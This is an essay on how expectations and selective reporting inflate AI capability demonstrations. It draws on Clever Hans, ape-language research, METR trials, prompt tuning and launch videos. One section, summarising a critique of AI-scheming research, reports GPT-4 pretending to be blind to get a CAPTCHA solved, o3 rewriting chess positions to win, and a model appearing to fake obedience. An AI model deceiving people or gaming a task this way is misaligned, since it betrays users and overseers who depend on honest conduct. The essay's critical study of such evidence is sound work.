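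Results this clean from such small groups should raise some doubts. Rosenthal reported that 12 of the programme's 20 studies could test for the effect, and that all 12 showed it to some degree. A footnote mentions a master's thesis by Ursula Ekren, with 8 experimenters and 32 volunteers, that found no effect on an intelligence-test task. Rosenthal called it well done but questioned whether its experimenters had been aware of the expectations Ekren meant to give them. He may be right, but this is also a methodological excuse for the one result that did not show the effect.

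Barber and Silver (1968) reviewed 31 studies in *Fact, Fiction, and the Experimenter Bias Effect* and concluded that most had not clearly demonstrated the effect. The following year, Barber and colleagues published five failed attempts to replicate it. Rosenthal and Rubin (1978) answered with *Interpersonal Expectancy Effects*, a review of 345 studies. The typical effect was about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for psychology, but it ranged from under 0.2 for reaction times and laboratory interviews to 1.7 for animal learning. Even a review this large is reassuring only to the extent that the original studies were free of the flexibility that Simmons and colleagues later described, and nobody in this field preregistered studies in the 1960s.

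Later work found a smaller and more conditional effect. Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, found that teachers' expectations do influence pupils, but usually only a little. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, retested the claim that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. They found no such effect when they timed participants automatically. In a second experiment, the effect appeared only when the experimenters believed that participants would slow down.

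Much of this dispute concerns whether an experimenter's hopes affect how the subject behaves, through tone of voice or gentle handling. A language model cannot see the developer's face, so her expectations can reach it only through what she types and how she sets it up. They can also affect what she does with the outputs, but Rosenthal's own evidence for that kind of effect is modest. His experimenters made few recording and arithmetic errors, though those who showed the most bias tended to make more and larger errors in favour of their hypothesis. The medical trials give better evidence of how expectation affects grading.

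### Clever Hans and Nim

The best-known cases of sincere people misreading a performance come from animal research. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a retired teacher in Berlin, showed crowds a horse called Clever Hans that answered arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. Von Osten believed the horse could do arithmetic, and he charged nothing for the shows. In 1904 a commission of experts looked for trickery and found none.

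The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew it, and nearly always wrong when the questioner did not or when blinkers hid the questioner from view. Pfungst concluded that questioners leaned forward slightly when Hans began tapping and raised their heads very slightly when he reached the right number, and that Hans had learned to stop when he saw their heads rise. Pfungst found this movement hard to suppress even after discovering it. The commission had found no fraud because the questioners were giving the cue unintentionally.

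According to Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), ape language research repeated the episode on a larger scale. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began raising a chimpanzee, Washoe, almost as a child, and she learned 132 signs from American Sign Language in the first few years. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water" and "bird". Many people took this for a new compound, but she may have been naming the water and the bird separately. Francine Patterson, who called herself the mother of the gorilla Koko, claimed that Koko knew more than 1,000 signs. Collaborators accused Patterson of over-interpreting the signs and picking the best anecdotes for the press. The researchers had huge numbers of signs to choose from and no estimate of how often an impressive pair would occur by chance.

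Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, started out believing that a chimpanzee could learn language. He named a chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, after the linguist Noam Chomsky, and hoped to take Nim to Africa as an interpreter among wild chimpanzees. But his team also kept extensive records of what Nim and the trainers did, including exchanges that nobody would have picked as highlights. In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, Terrace and colleagues (1979) analysed more than 19,000 of Nim's sign combinations.

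Some patterns in the counts of Nim's signs resembled grammar, but the videotapes supplied another explanation. The trainers had often just made the sign that Nim then produced, without realising that they were prompting him. Only about an eighth of his utterances on the tapes were spontaneous. Unlike a child's, his combinations did not grow richer as they grew longer. His longest, at 16 signs, began "Give orange me give eat orange me eat orange" and went on in the same way. Summerfield and colleagues note that earlier researchers had not ruled out a more mundane explanation, that apes kept signing more or less at random until they got food or tickling. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

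The recordings changed Terrace's mind because they showed the trainers as well as Nim, and included all of Nim's signing in the recorded sessions rather than only his successes. A film of his hundred best moments could not have done so, even if every moment was genuine. Other ape researchers objected that Nim's lessons had been too much like drills. O'Sullivan and Yeager (1989), in *Communicative Context and Linguistic Competence*, found that Nim signed spontaneously far more often in relaxed conversation than in training. That result weakens the claim that Nim mostly copied, but it doesn't show that he had grammar. AI developers often make the same objection, that the tester did not know how to bring out the ability, and they are sometimes right.

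### From apes to AI

Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote about ape-language research because they saw its mistakes recurring in research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They object that much of the evidence is anecdotal, many studies lack control conditions, few begin with a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and the write-ups attribute intentions too freely. They also describe the field as a small, close-knit community whose members sincerely worry about advanced AI and may therefore over-interpret ambiguous behaviour.

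One example from Summerfield and colleagues is the report that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Retellings often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model. The prompts are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much more help the researcher gave. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, the definition of "hacking" included unexpected moves, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but this definition would also count moves that were simply bad. Summerfield and colleagues accept the main result for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of games.

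One objection they anticipate is that a single case is enough when the worry is a worst-case scenario. They answer that when a tennis player calls a good serve out, we have to see whether it happens again to know if the player is cheating or made a mistake. The objection deserves more credit than they give it, because one genuine case does prove that a behaviour exists. The TaskRabbit story is weak instead because nobody can separate what the model did from what the researcher did.

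A second reply is that apes stayed the same, while AI improves every few months. Summerfield and colleagues concede that the comparison fails on this point, and that publishing rough findings early is sometimes justified. The concession matters because a developer in 2026 who expects the next model to succeed at a failed task has long experience to support her, whereas no one had reason to expect chimpanzees to become more capable.

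Some may object that the critics misrepresent researchers who fear future scheming more than present scheming. The critics reply that those researchers' titles and abstracts make claims about current models. Others may object that the stakes justify accepting weaker evidence. The critics reply that people should first assess the evidence without bias and then decide how cautiously to act. This second reply seems right, and it applies equally to a company with high hopes for a product. The critics are criticizing the methods of papers up to mid-2025. They say explicitly that scheming may be possible, and their argument gives no reason to dismiss later, better-controlled evidence of it.

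The comparison with capability demonstrations is looser, since the researchers being criticised feared the behaviour and had no product to sell. AI researchers are also less exposed to the Clever Hans effect than animal trainers are. A complete log of prompts, settings and tool calls contains nearly every hint the model received, while Terrace needed film to spot the cues trainers gave with their hands.

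Half a century earlier, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) warned of a subtler kind of hint in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. A programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to show, and may mislead many people, himself most of all. McDermott suggested naming it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood. Summerfield and colleagues make a similar complaint about recent papers. They counted 137 uses of "pretending" in one study of a model that appeared to fake obedience. McDermott also criticised colleagues for describing the program they meant to build when only a preliminary version existed, and thought the field was "starving for a few carefully documented failures".

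### What AI users and developers get wrong

The best evidence that people misjudge AI while using it comes from a trial by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

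The trial was small and the tools are now old, so it is weak evidence about whether AI speeds up programmers today. Its finding about self-knowledge is more durable. The programmers did the work themselves and recorded their own times, yet they ended with roughly the belief they had started with.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the programmers' expectations had distorted the sample. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed admitted to holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant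 finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also put people off.

In this case the enthusiasts made AI look worse, because they withheld the tasks on which they expected it to help most. A developer choosing clips for a launch video would have kept those tasks. Sincere expectations can therefore bias a result in either direction, depending on where in the process people act on them.

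A separate survey by METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much AI helped them. The median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording, and three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier gap between perceived and real speed. If so, learning about the bias may reduce it, though staff might also have overcorrected or had different work to do. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could inspect public work by only two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. It acknowledged that its reviewers might be biased. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed had responded.

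People who build AI have unusually high expectations of it. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91% of responding Anthropic staff, but only 39% of US adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees in August 2026, according to a Korean-language summary by Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. The public could answer "don't know", and the analysis excluded those answers, whereas staff could only skip a question. In a repeat survey in September, the public's figure for a Nobel-level discovery was 44%, which barely narrows the gap. In 2024, Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* also found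 that experts and the public made very different predictions.

Yet staff and the public largely agreed on what AI could already do, which counts against the crude account that developers see abilities nobody else can. But the survey respondents estimated when AI could match skilled professionals at eight kinds of work, from writing routine emails to making scientific discoveries, and did not grade any doubtful outputs.

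The groups did differ in how much time they said AI already saved them. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said that a task took them a quarter of the usual time or less. Staff may have better tools, more practice and more suitable tasks, or they may be misjudging their speed, as the programmers METR studied did. Sacher and colleagues measured beliefs, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right.

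The high forecasts also matter because someone who thinks that AI will soon do most jobs has good reason to regard a failed attempt as temporary and try again. Her forecast may well be right, since staff see unreleased models that the public does not. But even if she is right about 2030, 66 successes in 219 attempts is a success rate of about 30%, not 66%.

None of these studies directly examined how AI developers choose what to publish. Retrying only the failures, and counting any later success, inflates the success rate in any field. There is also good evidence from psychology and medicine that people scrutinise unwelcome results more closely, and AI developers are probably no exception. But we can only guess from other fields how often developers retry only failures and how much this adds to a typical published result. Researchers could test this by giving developers the same set of outputs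 to assess, telling half of them that the outputs came from a promising new model and half that they came from an obsolete one, and counting how many failures each group excused or asked to rerun.

### Belief and incentives

Developers also have careers, and their employers have products to sell. These pressures often push developers towards the results they already expect. Summerfield and colleagues find a similar mix of motives in the ape research, where scientists hoped for lasting fame and had also grown fond of the animals they were raising.

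Rosenthal tried to separate expectation from motivation. The students training rats all wanted their animals to perform well, because they could not go on to the next experiment otherwise, but those who expected dull rats still got poor results. Among 36 experimenters who received little or no pay and no instruction to bias their results, expectations accounted for 18% of the variation in the data. Among 30 who had stronger incentives or more explicit instructions to bias their results, the data tended weakly in the opposite direction from their expectations. Rosenthal suggested that people who felt bribed resisted the expected result, out of integrity or a wish not to be controlled. The groups were small, and a salary or a block of shares may not feel like a bribe to its recipient, so these results don't show that commercial incentives make AI developers more careful.

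METR's first trial provides cleaner evidence that belief can mislead without a commercial motive, because the programmers were not selling AI tools and gained nothing by overrating them. A company's internal records could help separate sincere belief from commercial motive. If its private test reports are as optimistic as its announcements, the staff probably believe what they publish. More cautious private reports would mean that the distortion arose when someone decided what to release.

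Incentives can also bias results without changing anyone's mind. If ten teams test a model and the company funds the one with the most striking result, that team is likely to have been lucky, generous in its grading or unusually persistent. Its members may sincerely believe in the result, and because the company selected them for it, they will be choosing the demonstrations next year.

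## How does rewriting the prompt beforehand change what is shown?

A developer usually revises her prompt before she decides which runs to count. She reads the output, changes the instructions and tries again, a practice called prompt iteration. This is how people normally work with language models, and it often improves the results. It is also a search in which she judges each version of the prompt by the output she hopes to show, and stops when that output is good.

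Suppose the trip-booking agent fails because it types the date in the wrong order. The developer adds a line about dates. The agent then picks the wrong airport, so she names the right one. Then a pop-up window blocks it, so she tells it to close the window. The agent books the trip with the eighth version of the prompt. Each added line was a sensible fix, but the prompt has partly become directions for booking this trip on this website. A customer booking a different trip would need different fixes, and would have to notice the agent's errors to make them.

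The developer may also credit rewrites that did nothing, because each new prompt comes with a new attempt. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time whatever she writes, five attempts with useless rewrites have an 83% chance of including at least one success, and she will probably conclude that her last change solved the problem. To find out whether it did, she would have to run the old and new prompts many times each. Even if a rewrite raised the success rate from 30% to 50%, she would need more than 90 runs of each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

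### Why a tuned prompt needs new tasks

Machine-learning researchers try not to test a model on the data they used to fit it, since the model may have learned features peculiar to those data. A prompt can be fitted to a task in the same way. One version can beat another because it is better in general, because it suits that particular task, or by chance. Rerunning the same task removes only the effect of chance, while trying the prompt on new tasks also removes the advantage of suiting the original one.

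A prompt's task-specific advantage can be much larger than its general one. Suppose a developer tests ten prompts, running each often enough to average out chance variation. Their general quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, and their suitability for any particular task is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15. If she picks the best prompt for one task, it will beat the average prompt by about 23 points on that task but by only 0.4 points on others. Anyone who reruns her demonstration will get the same 23-point lead. If she instead picks the best prompt for a set of 50 tasks, it will lead by about 4.5 points on those tasks and 2.1 points on new ones.

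She should therefore tune the prompt on one set of tasks, stop changing it, and report its score on another set. If she dislikes that score and rewrites the prompt again, the second set has become part of the tuning and she needs a third.

A single demonstration has no second set of tasks on which to test the prompt. Vaccaro notes the same difficulty in behavioural experiments on AI agents, where the experiment is itself the evaluation, so researchers have nothing to hold back. This doesn't matter for showing that a model can do something at all, because a proof produced with a prompt tailored to one theorem is still a proof. Tailoring is also harmless if the prompt comes with the product. A company that sells an agent for one airline's website can reasonably tune it for that website. Tailoring becomes a problem when viewers take the output as a sign of what the model would do with their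 own tasks and wording.

### How much the wording matters

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) recounts an early measurement by Sclar and colleagues, who found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompts that differed only in format. Those models are long out of date, but later ones are also sensitive to format. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 characters as the separator between the worked examples at the start of a prompt. GPT-4o scored 78.6% on MMLU when the separator was "@" and 33.0% when it was a question mark. They could make any of the open models they tested rank first among those models by choosing the right character.

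Some of this sensitivity comes from the grading. Many benchmarks use simple software that looks for an answer in a fixed format or compares the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions with 12 different prompts. With the usual grading, Gemma-2's accuracy on one set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer was correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Human graders largely agreed with that judge.

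Hua and colleagues make a good case that models vary less than their scores do. But whether or not they are right, a developer who picks the highest-scoring prompt benefits. A prompt that makes correct answers easier for the scoring software to recognise will raise the score without making the model any better at science.

Wording still affects the scores of more recent models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The most harmful change to individual words, such as typing errors or extra spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered Opus's score by less than half a point but GPT-5's by almost 6. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more.

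Reasoning does not reliably reduce the losses caused by changes to a prompt, though. When Opus worked through the questions in writing, its average loss from three kinds of word-level change fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 lost an average of 14.7 points to typing errors in its thinking mode, compared with about 9 in its standard mode, on tests of 100 questions each.

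*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoided most grading problems by asking for answers of an exact length, which software can check by counting words. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, complied 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" but only 28.9% of the time with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". In a related test with nine models, a positive instruction that put the number near the end of the sentence also reduced compliance, from 54.9% to 36.7%.

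These gaps between the best and worst prompts overstate what a developer can gain by choosing among them, because she would otherwise have used an ordinary prompt. The table compares the best and worst versions with an ordinary one or, for GPT-4o, with the average version.

| Models and test | What changed | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on MMLU (Su and colleagues) | 30 separators | +9.3 points | −36.3 points |
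| Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks (Romanou and colleagues) | Extra characters around the prompt | +1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5 on six benchmarks (Romanou and colleagues) | Extra characters around the prompt | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Eleven models on exact word counts (Zhan and colleagues) | Six wordings | +0.7 | −20.5 |

On a large benchmark, trying superficial variations of the prompt may add only a point or so to a recent model's score. A developer could gain much more by giving her own model a good prompt and a rival's model a bad one. When Zhan and colleagues changed the instruction to "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth. Deliberate improvements to a prompt can also change a score more than superficial variations do, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found when they explicitly told GPT-5 what the grader would check.

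Rewording a prompt changes results on individual questions far more than it changes averages, and a capability demonstration often consists of a single task. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o 198 graduate-level science questions, 100 times each per prompt. Some prompts began "Please answer the following question" and others "I order you to answer the following question". On one question, the two openings produced success rates 61 percentage points apart. On another, the gap was 63 points in the opposite direction. Across all the questions, they found no significant difference between the two openings.

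Hua and colleagues found a similar pattern even with human grading. They took 50 questions from the same benchmark and put each one to Gemma-2 with all 12 prompts. The 12 answers all got the same verdict on only 52% of the questions. On the other 24 questions, a developer could have shown either a success or a failure just by choosing the prompt. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent on questions like these. But Romanou and colleagues attribute more than a quarter of the variation in the commercial models' results to changes in verdict on the same question. That share is an upper limit, since they ran each version once and some verdicts may have changed by chance.

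### Cheap reruns and many defensible choices

The prompt is only one of the things a developer can adjust after seeing an output. Of the 31 choices on Vaccaro's list, five concern the prompt: its wording, the examples in it, the amount of context, any retrieved documents and the order of the instructions. Combining six wordings, three models, three temperatures and two rules for retrying refusals gives 108 versions of one experiment.

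Vaccaro's central argument is that experiments with AI agents offer many defensible choices and are also cheap to rerun, a rare combination. Experiments on people offer many choices too, but each new version means recruiting and paying more participants. Traditional machine-learning benchmarks cost little to rerun, but their fixed questions and scoring rules leave less to choose. With AI agents, therefore, nothing forces a researcher to stop trying new versions.

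The argument applies best to chatbot answers and short agent runs. A run that uses many agents for days is expensive, which limits how many prompts developers can try.

Vaccaro's anchoring simulation had 2,430 versions, one for each combination of nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's question), three distances between the anchor and a reasonable estimate, three ways of mentioning the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On an index where zero means no effect and human studies typically find 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could pick three models from different families that all showed a human-like effect and present their agreement as a check on the finding. Readers would think the finding was robust, even though the researcher had selected those results from a much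 larger set that conflicted.

The simulation doesn't show how much of this spread came from wording. Some of it may reflect real differences in how susceptible the nine models are, or in how well an anchor works for different questions, rather than the researcher's flexibility. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring. Still, the simulation establishes that a reader who sees one combination can't infer what results the others would have given.

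### Is prompt iteration a form of p-hacking?

P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until the result becomes statistically significant. In the opinion paper *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch and Feger (2025) argue that researchers who use language models to analyse data do something very similar when they rewrite a prompt until the model gives the desired output. They suggest calling this PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". They want these researchers to document how they arrived at their prompts, and advise against using language models for most analyses.

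Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much researchers' choice of model and prompt can change their findings. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science, using 18 models and several wordings of each prompt, and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting labels. Among the hypotheses for which the correct labels showed no significant effect, 94.4% appeared significant with at least one combination of model and prompt. With only the seven best models, 69.7% did. Because the model varied as well as the prompt, these figures don't isolate the effect of the prompt.

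Baumann and colleagues found, however, that the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variation they could explain in the risk of a wrong conclusion. The two findings are compatible because prompt styles differed little in risk on average, but a researcher who looks at the results first can still pick whichever combination gives the wanted answer for a particular hypothesis. General advice to write prompts carefully therefore offers little protection.

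Rewriting a prompt before a demonstration resembles p-hacking in that a person tries many defensible options, sees what each one yields and reports one, and the reader can't tell how many there were. The comparison is weaker for the results, because a better prompt can make a model succeed where it used to fail, whereas no choice of analysis can make a false hypothesis true. A developer who finds such a prompt misleads people only if she implies that a simple request was enough, or that the prompt would work as well on other problems.

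Another difference from p-hacking is that a prompt that fits one task can pass any number of exact reruns, as in the example with the 23-point lead, while a p-hacked finding tends to disappear when someone collects new data. A tester therefore has to change the task, the wording or the model to see whether the result holds.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) varied the model, applying 11 combinations of prompts and settings to 20 LLMs on two tasks with known answers. One task was to identify AI-written peer reviews in a set from 2020, when presumably people had written them all. The other was to judge from food diaries on which of two days a person had eaten fewer calories. In 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the food diaries, a combination that gave a false result on one model did not give one on the next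 model released. They base a form of preregistration on this finding.

The results suggest that people can fit a prompt to a model as well as to a task, but the food-diary figure is weak evidence. A result counted as false if the model chose the second day in at least 53% of about 100 pairs. A model that guessed at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so about 69% of its false results would disappear on the next model by chance alone. The review results might also have arisen because later models were better at recognising human writing.

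Kosch and Feger also argue that statistical techniques are neutral even when people misuse them, whereas a language model's training biases its output, so even correct use can't guarantee a valid analysis. This bias matters when the model's judgement is the evidence, as in labelling interviews, but much less when software can check the output independently, as with the Jacobian counterexample. They also think prompt-hacking is harder to uncover because outputs vary from run to run. Testers can deal with that variation by running the same prompt many times, but they rarely see the prompts the developer rejected, which is a bigger obstacle.

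### How prompts pass on part of the answer

A prompter can also contribute to the solution by naming a useful theorem, pointing out an error or telling the model to switch approaches. Even telling the model only that an answer is wrong gives it information. Suppose a model can only guess at a question with four possible answers, and the prompter tells it when a guess is wrong. If it never repeats an answer, its chance of having found the right one is 25% after one guess, 50% after two, 75% after three and 100% after four. A screenshot of the last reply would show a correct answer, even though the model had only guessed.

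Correcting a model reveals less on an open problem, because there are countless wrong answers. Choosing its strategy can reveal more than correcting it does. If only one of ten plausible approaches works, someone trying them in random order will need five or six tries on average, and a prompter who names the right one saves all but the last of those tries. Telling a model to keep going adds no mathematics, but it does convey a judgement that the target is worth pursuing. In the work on the HAWK signature scheme, a person made that judgement.

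Mossel (2026) argues in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* that without the transcript, nobody can tell how much of a discovery came from the model and how much from the scientists' prompts. Mossel would call an AI discovery scientifically valid only if its developers released the transcript, the training data, the training code and the model. That is too strict for a result that others can check directly, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who found it. But the demand for a transcript is reasonable when dividing the credit, and Mossel considers it the easiest of the four to meet.

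Most developers of automated research systems don't release enough to reconstruct what happened in a run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 such systems and found released code for 83% of them, but execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) for only 38%. With the code alone, others can run the system again, but they can't see what people typed during the original run.

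With a transcript, someone can test how much the hints mattered by deleting one and seeing whether the model still succeeds, or by giving the same hints to a much weaker model. If the weaker model also succeeds, the original success was probably due mostly to the hints.

A single transcript may still not show where the ideas in it came from. Mossel notes that many systems carry summaries from one chat into the next, so a conversation that looks new can contain earlier help. The developer also remembers earlier chats. Suppose a model finds a promising approach in one conversation but makes an error carrying it out, and the developer opens a new conversation by recommending that approach. A reader who sees only the second transcript would credit the developer with the model's idea.

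## What have prominent AI demonstrations left out?

Few public demonstrations come with transcripts, and most omit the number of attempts. One of the earliest famous ones included that number. In February 2019, OpenAI's post *Better Language Models and Their Implications* introduced the language model GPT-2. The post included a news story that the model had continued from two human-written sentences about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The story had a named biologist and quotations, and OpenAI labelled it "10 tries".

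OpenAI also labelled GPT-2's other samples with the number of tries, which ranged from one to 25 for an essay against recycling. It added that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones. Most later launches disclosed less. Even so, a label such as "10 tries" is ambiguous. Staff may have generated ten texts and chosen the best, in which case several may have been good, or they may have stopped at the first good text after nine failures.

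Sincere belief explains the choice of the unicorn text well. The staff thought the model was impressive, picked a sample that showed it, and told readers roughly how selective they had been.

### Gemini and Devin

In December 2023 Google launched its Gemini models with a six-minute video in which someone draws a duck, hides a ball under a cup and makes hand gestures while a synthetic voice comments, apparently live. The spoken conversation never took place. Google later confirmed to the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that its staff had typed the prompts and given the model still frames from the footage.

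Google's developer blog published the real prompts on launch day. In the video, a hand silently makes three gestures and the voice recognises the game of rock, paper, scissors. According to the blog, staff gave the model all three pictures at once and asked what the person was doing, adding "Hint: it's a game." In a note under the video, Google said only that it had cut the delays and shortened the answers. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leaders, replied to critics that the prompts and outputs were real, and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini could look like.

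Staging explains this video better than sincere selection does, because its editors knew they were showing a conversation that had not happened. That doesn't mean anyone at Google doubted the model. Vinyals's defence recalls McDermott's 1976 complaint about colleagues who described the program they meant to build. A developer can do that while fully confident in the finished product. Gemini did recognise the game, but the video didn't show the hint or the hand-picked frames, so viewers could not tell how much help it had needed.

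The start-up Cognition introduced its coding agent Devin in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. One launch video showed Devin doing a job from the freelance website Upwork. The client wanted instructions for running an existing road-damage detector on a rented Amazon server. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, reviewed the recording and pointed out that Devin ran the detector but did not deliver the instructions. Some of the errors Devin fixed were in files it had written itself. Brown did the job in a little over half an hour, while timestamps in the video suggested that Devin had taken many hours.

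The video included no count of the other jobs Cognition had tried. The company did publish a benchmark result, in which Devin fixed 79 of 570 software faults, or 13.9%. Three engineers at the research lab Answer.AI later had a similar success rate. They reported in January 2025 that Devin had succeeded on 3 of their 20 tasks and failed on 14, with 3 unclear.

Sincere or careless selection seems more likely here than staging, because the recording was detailed enough for Brown to find its weaknesses, and a faked one probably would not have been. Publishing the 13.9% figure is weaker evidence of good faith, since it was a record at the time and Cognition had every reason to publicize it. Anyone who knew the figure could have guessed that most such jobs would fail, but few people who watch a launch video also read the technical report.

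### Erdős problems, solved and already solved

AI mathematics offers better evidence than product videos do. Outsiders can check a proof, so their disputes about a demonstration are mainly about how the result was produced. OpenAI and its critics have also written a good deal about that process.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, runs a website that tracks which of Paul Erdős's mathematical problems are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. The website listed a problem as open if Bloom personally knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the answers. Weil deleted the post. When OpenAI announced a genuine discovery seven months later, eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old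 Math Problem* still mentioned the backlash.

Deliberate deception is a poor explanation, since anyone could refute the claim by opening the papers. OpenAI researchers had earlier described the work, accurately, as finding solutions to problems that the website listed as open. "Finding a solution" can mean discovering a proof or looking one up, and someone who expects AI to solve open problems will tend to read it the first way. Nobody had to hide a failed attempt, because the model had done something useful by finding existing solutions, and Weil's expectation led him to present them as new.

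By January 2026 models were actually solving a few of these problems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* gives January 4 as the date of the first autonomous solution confirmed by Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA. Later that month Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281, in number theory. Tao thought this was perhaps the clearest case so far of AI solving an open mathematical problem, and judged the proof "rather different" from earlier proofs that might have influenced the model.

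Tao also warned that positive results go viral while negative ones rarely appear in print. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven had built a database of attempts to solve Erdős problems with AI. According to The Decoder, only 1% to 2% of the attempts had succeeded, mostly on the easier problems.

At such low rates, selection can mislead readers even if everyone is honest. Suppose 500 people each try one problem once, with a 1.5% chance of success, and only those who succeed write about it. About seven or eight posts will appear, each truthfully reporting a success on the first attempt. A reader who treats any of these posts as an ordinary single attempt will greatly overrate the model, because the successes were selected from many people's attempts rather than from one person's runs.

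The database corrects for this only to the extent that people recorded their failures. People who gave up after ten minutes probably didn't record theirs, so the true rate was probably even lower. The figure also mixes easy problems with hard ones and describes the models of early 2026, so it doesn't show what current models can do.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model and noted that human mathematicians substantially improved it within weeks. eWeek quoted OpenAI as saying that it had evaluated the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" and that "in this case" the model had produced a proof.

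OpenAI acknowledged that the model had been tried on other problems but didn't say how many. A mathematician deciding whether to give such a model one of her own problems would want to know, because one notable success in ten problems would justify much more hope than one in 700.

### A week with First Proof

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) tried to test AI on research mathematics without most of these ambiguities. They posed ten questions from their own research that they had answered but not yet published, each with an answer of about five pages or less. They posted the answers online in encrypted form and invited people to try the questions for about a week and, ideally, share complete transcripts.

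The organisers had given public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, one chance at each question. To keep the procedure clear, they neither coached the models nor reran the questions, although they expected coaching to produce better answers. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for problems 9 and 10 were correct. A proof nearly identical to the one for problem 9 turned out to exist already. A sketch of the proof for problem 1 had also been online, but the models failed to fill in the gaps.

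Selection could have affected the organisers' result too. To probe the limits of what AI systems could do, Abouzaid and colleagues tried about 20 questions on them before settling on ten. If they had kept mainly the questions the models failed, the models would have looked worse than they were on typical lemmas. But the organisers did not list failure as a criterion for choosing a question, and they disclosed that they had tried more than ten.

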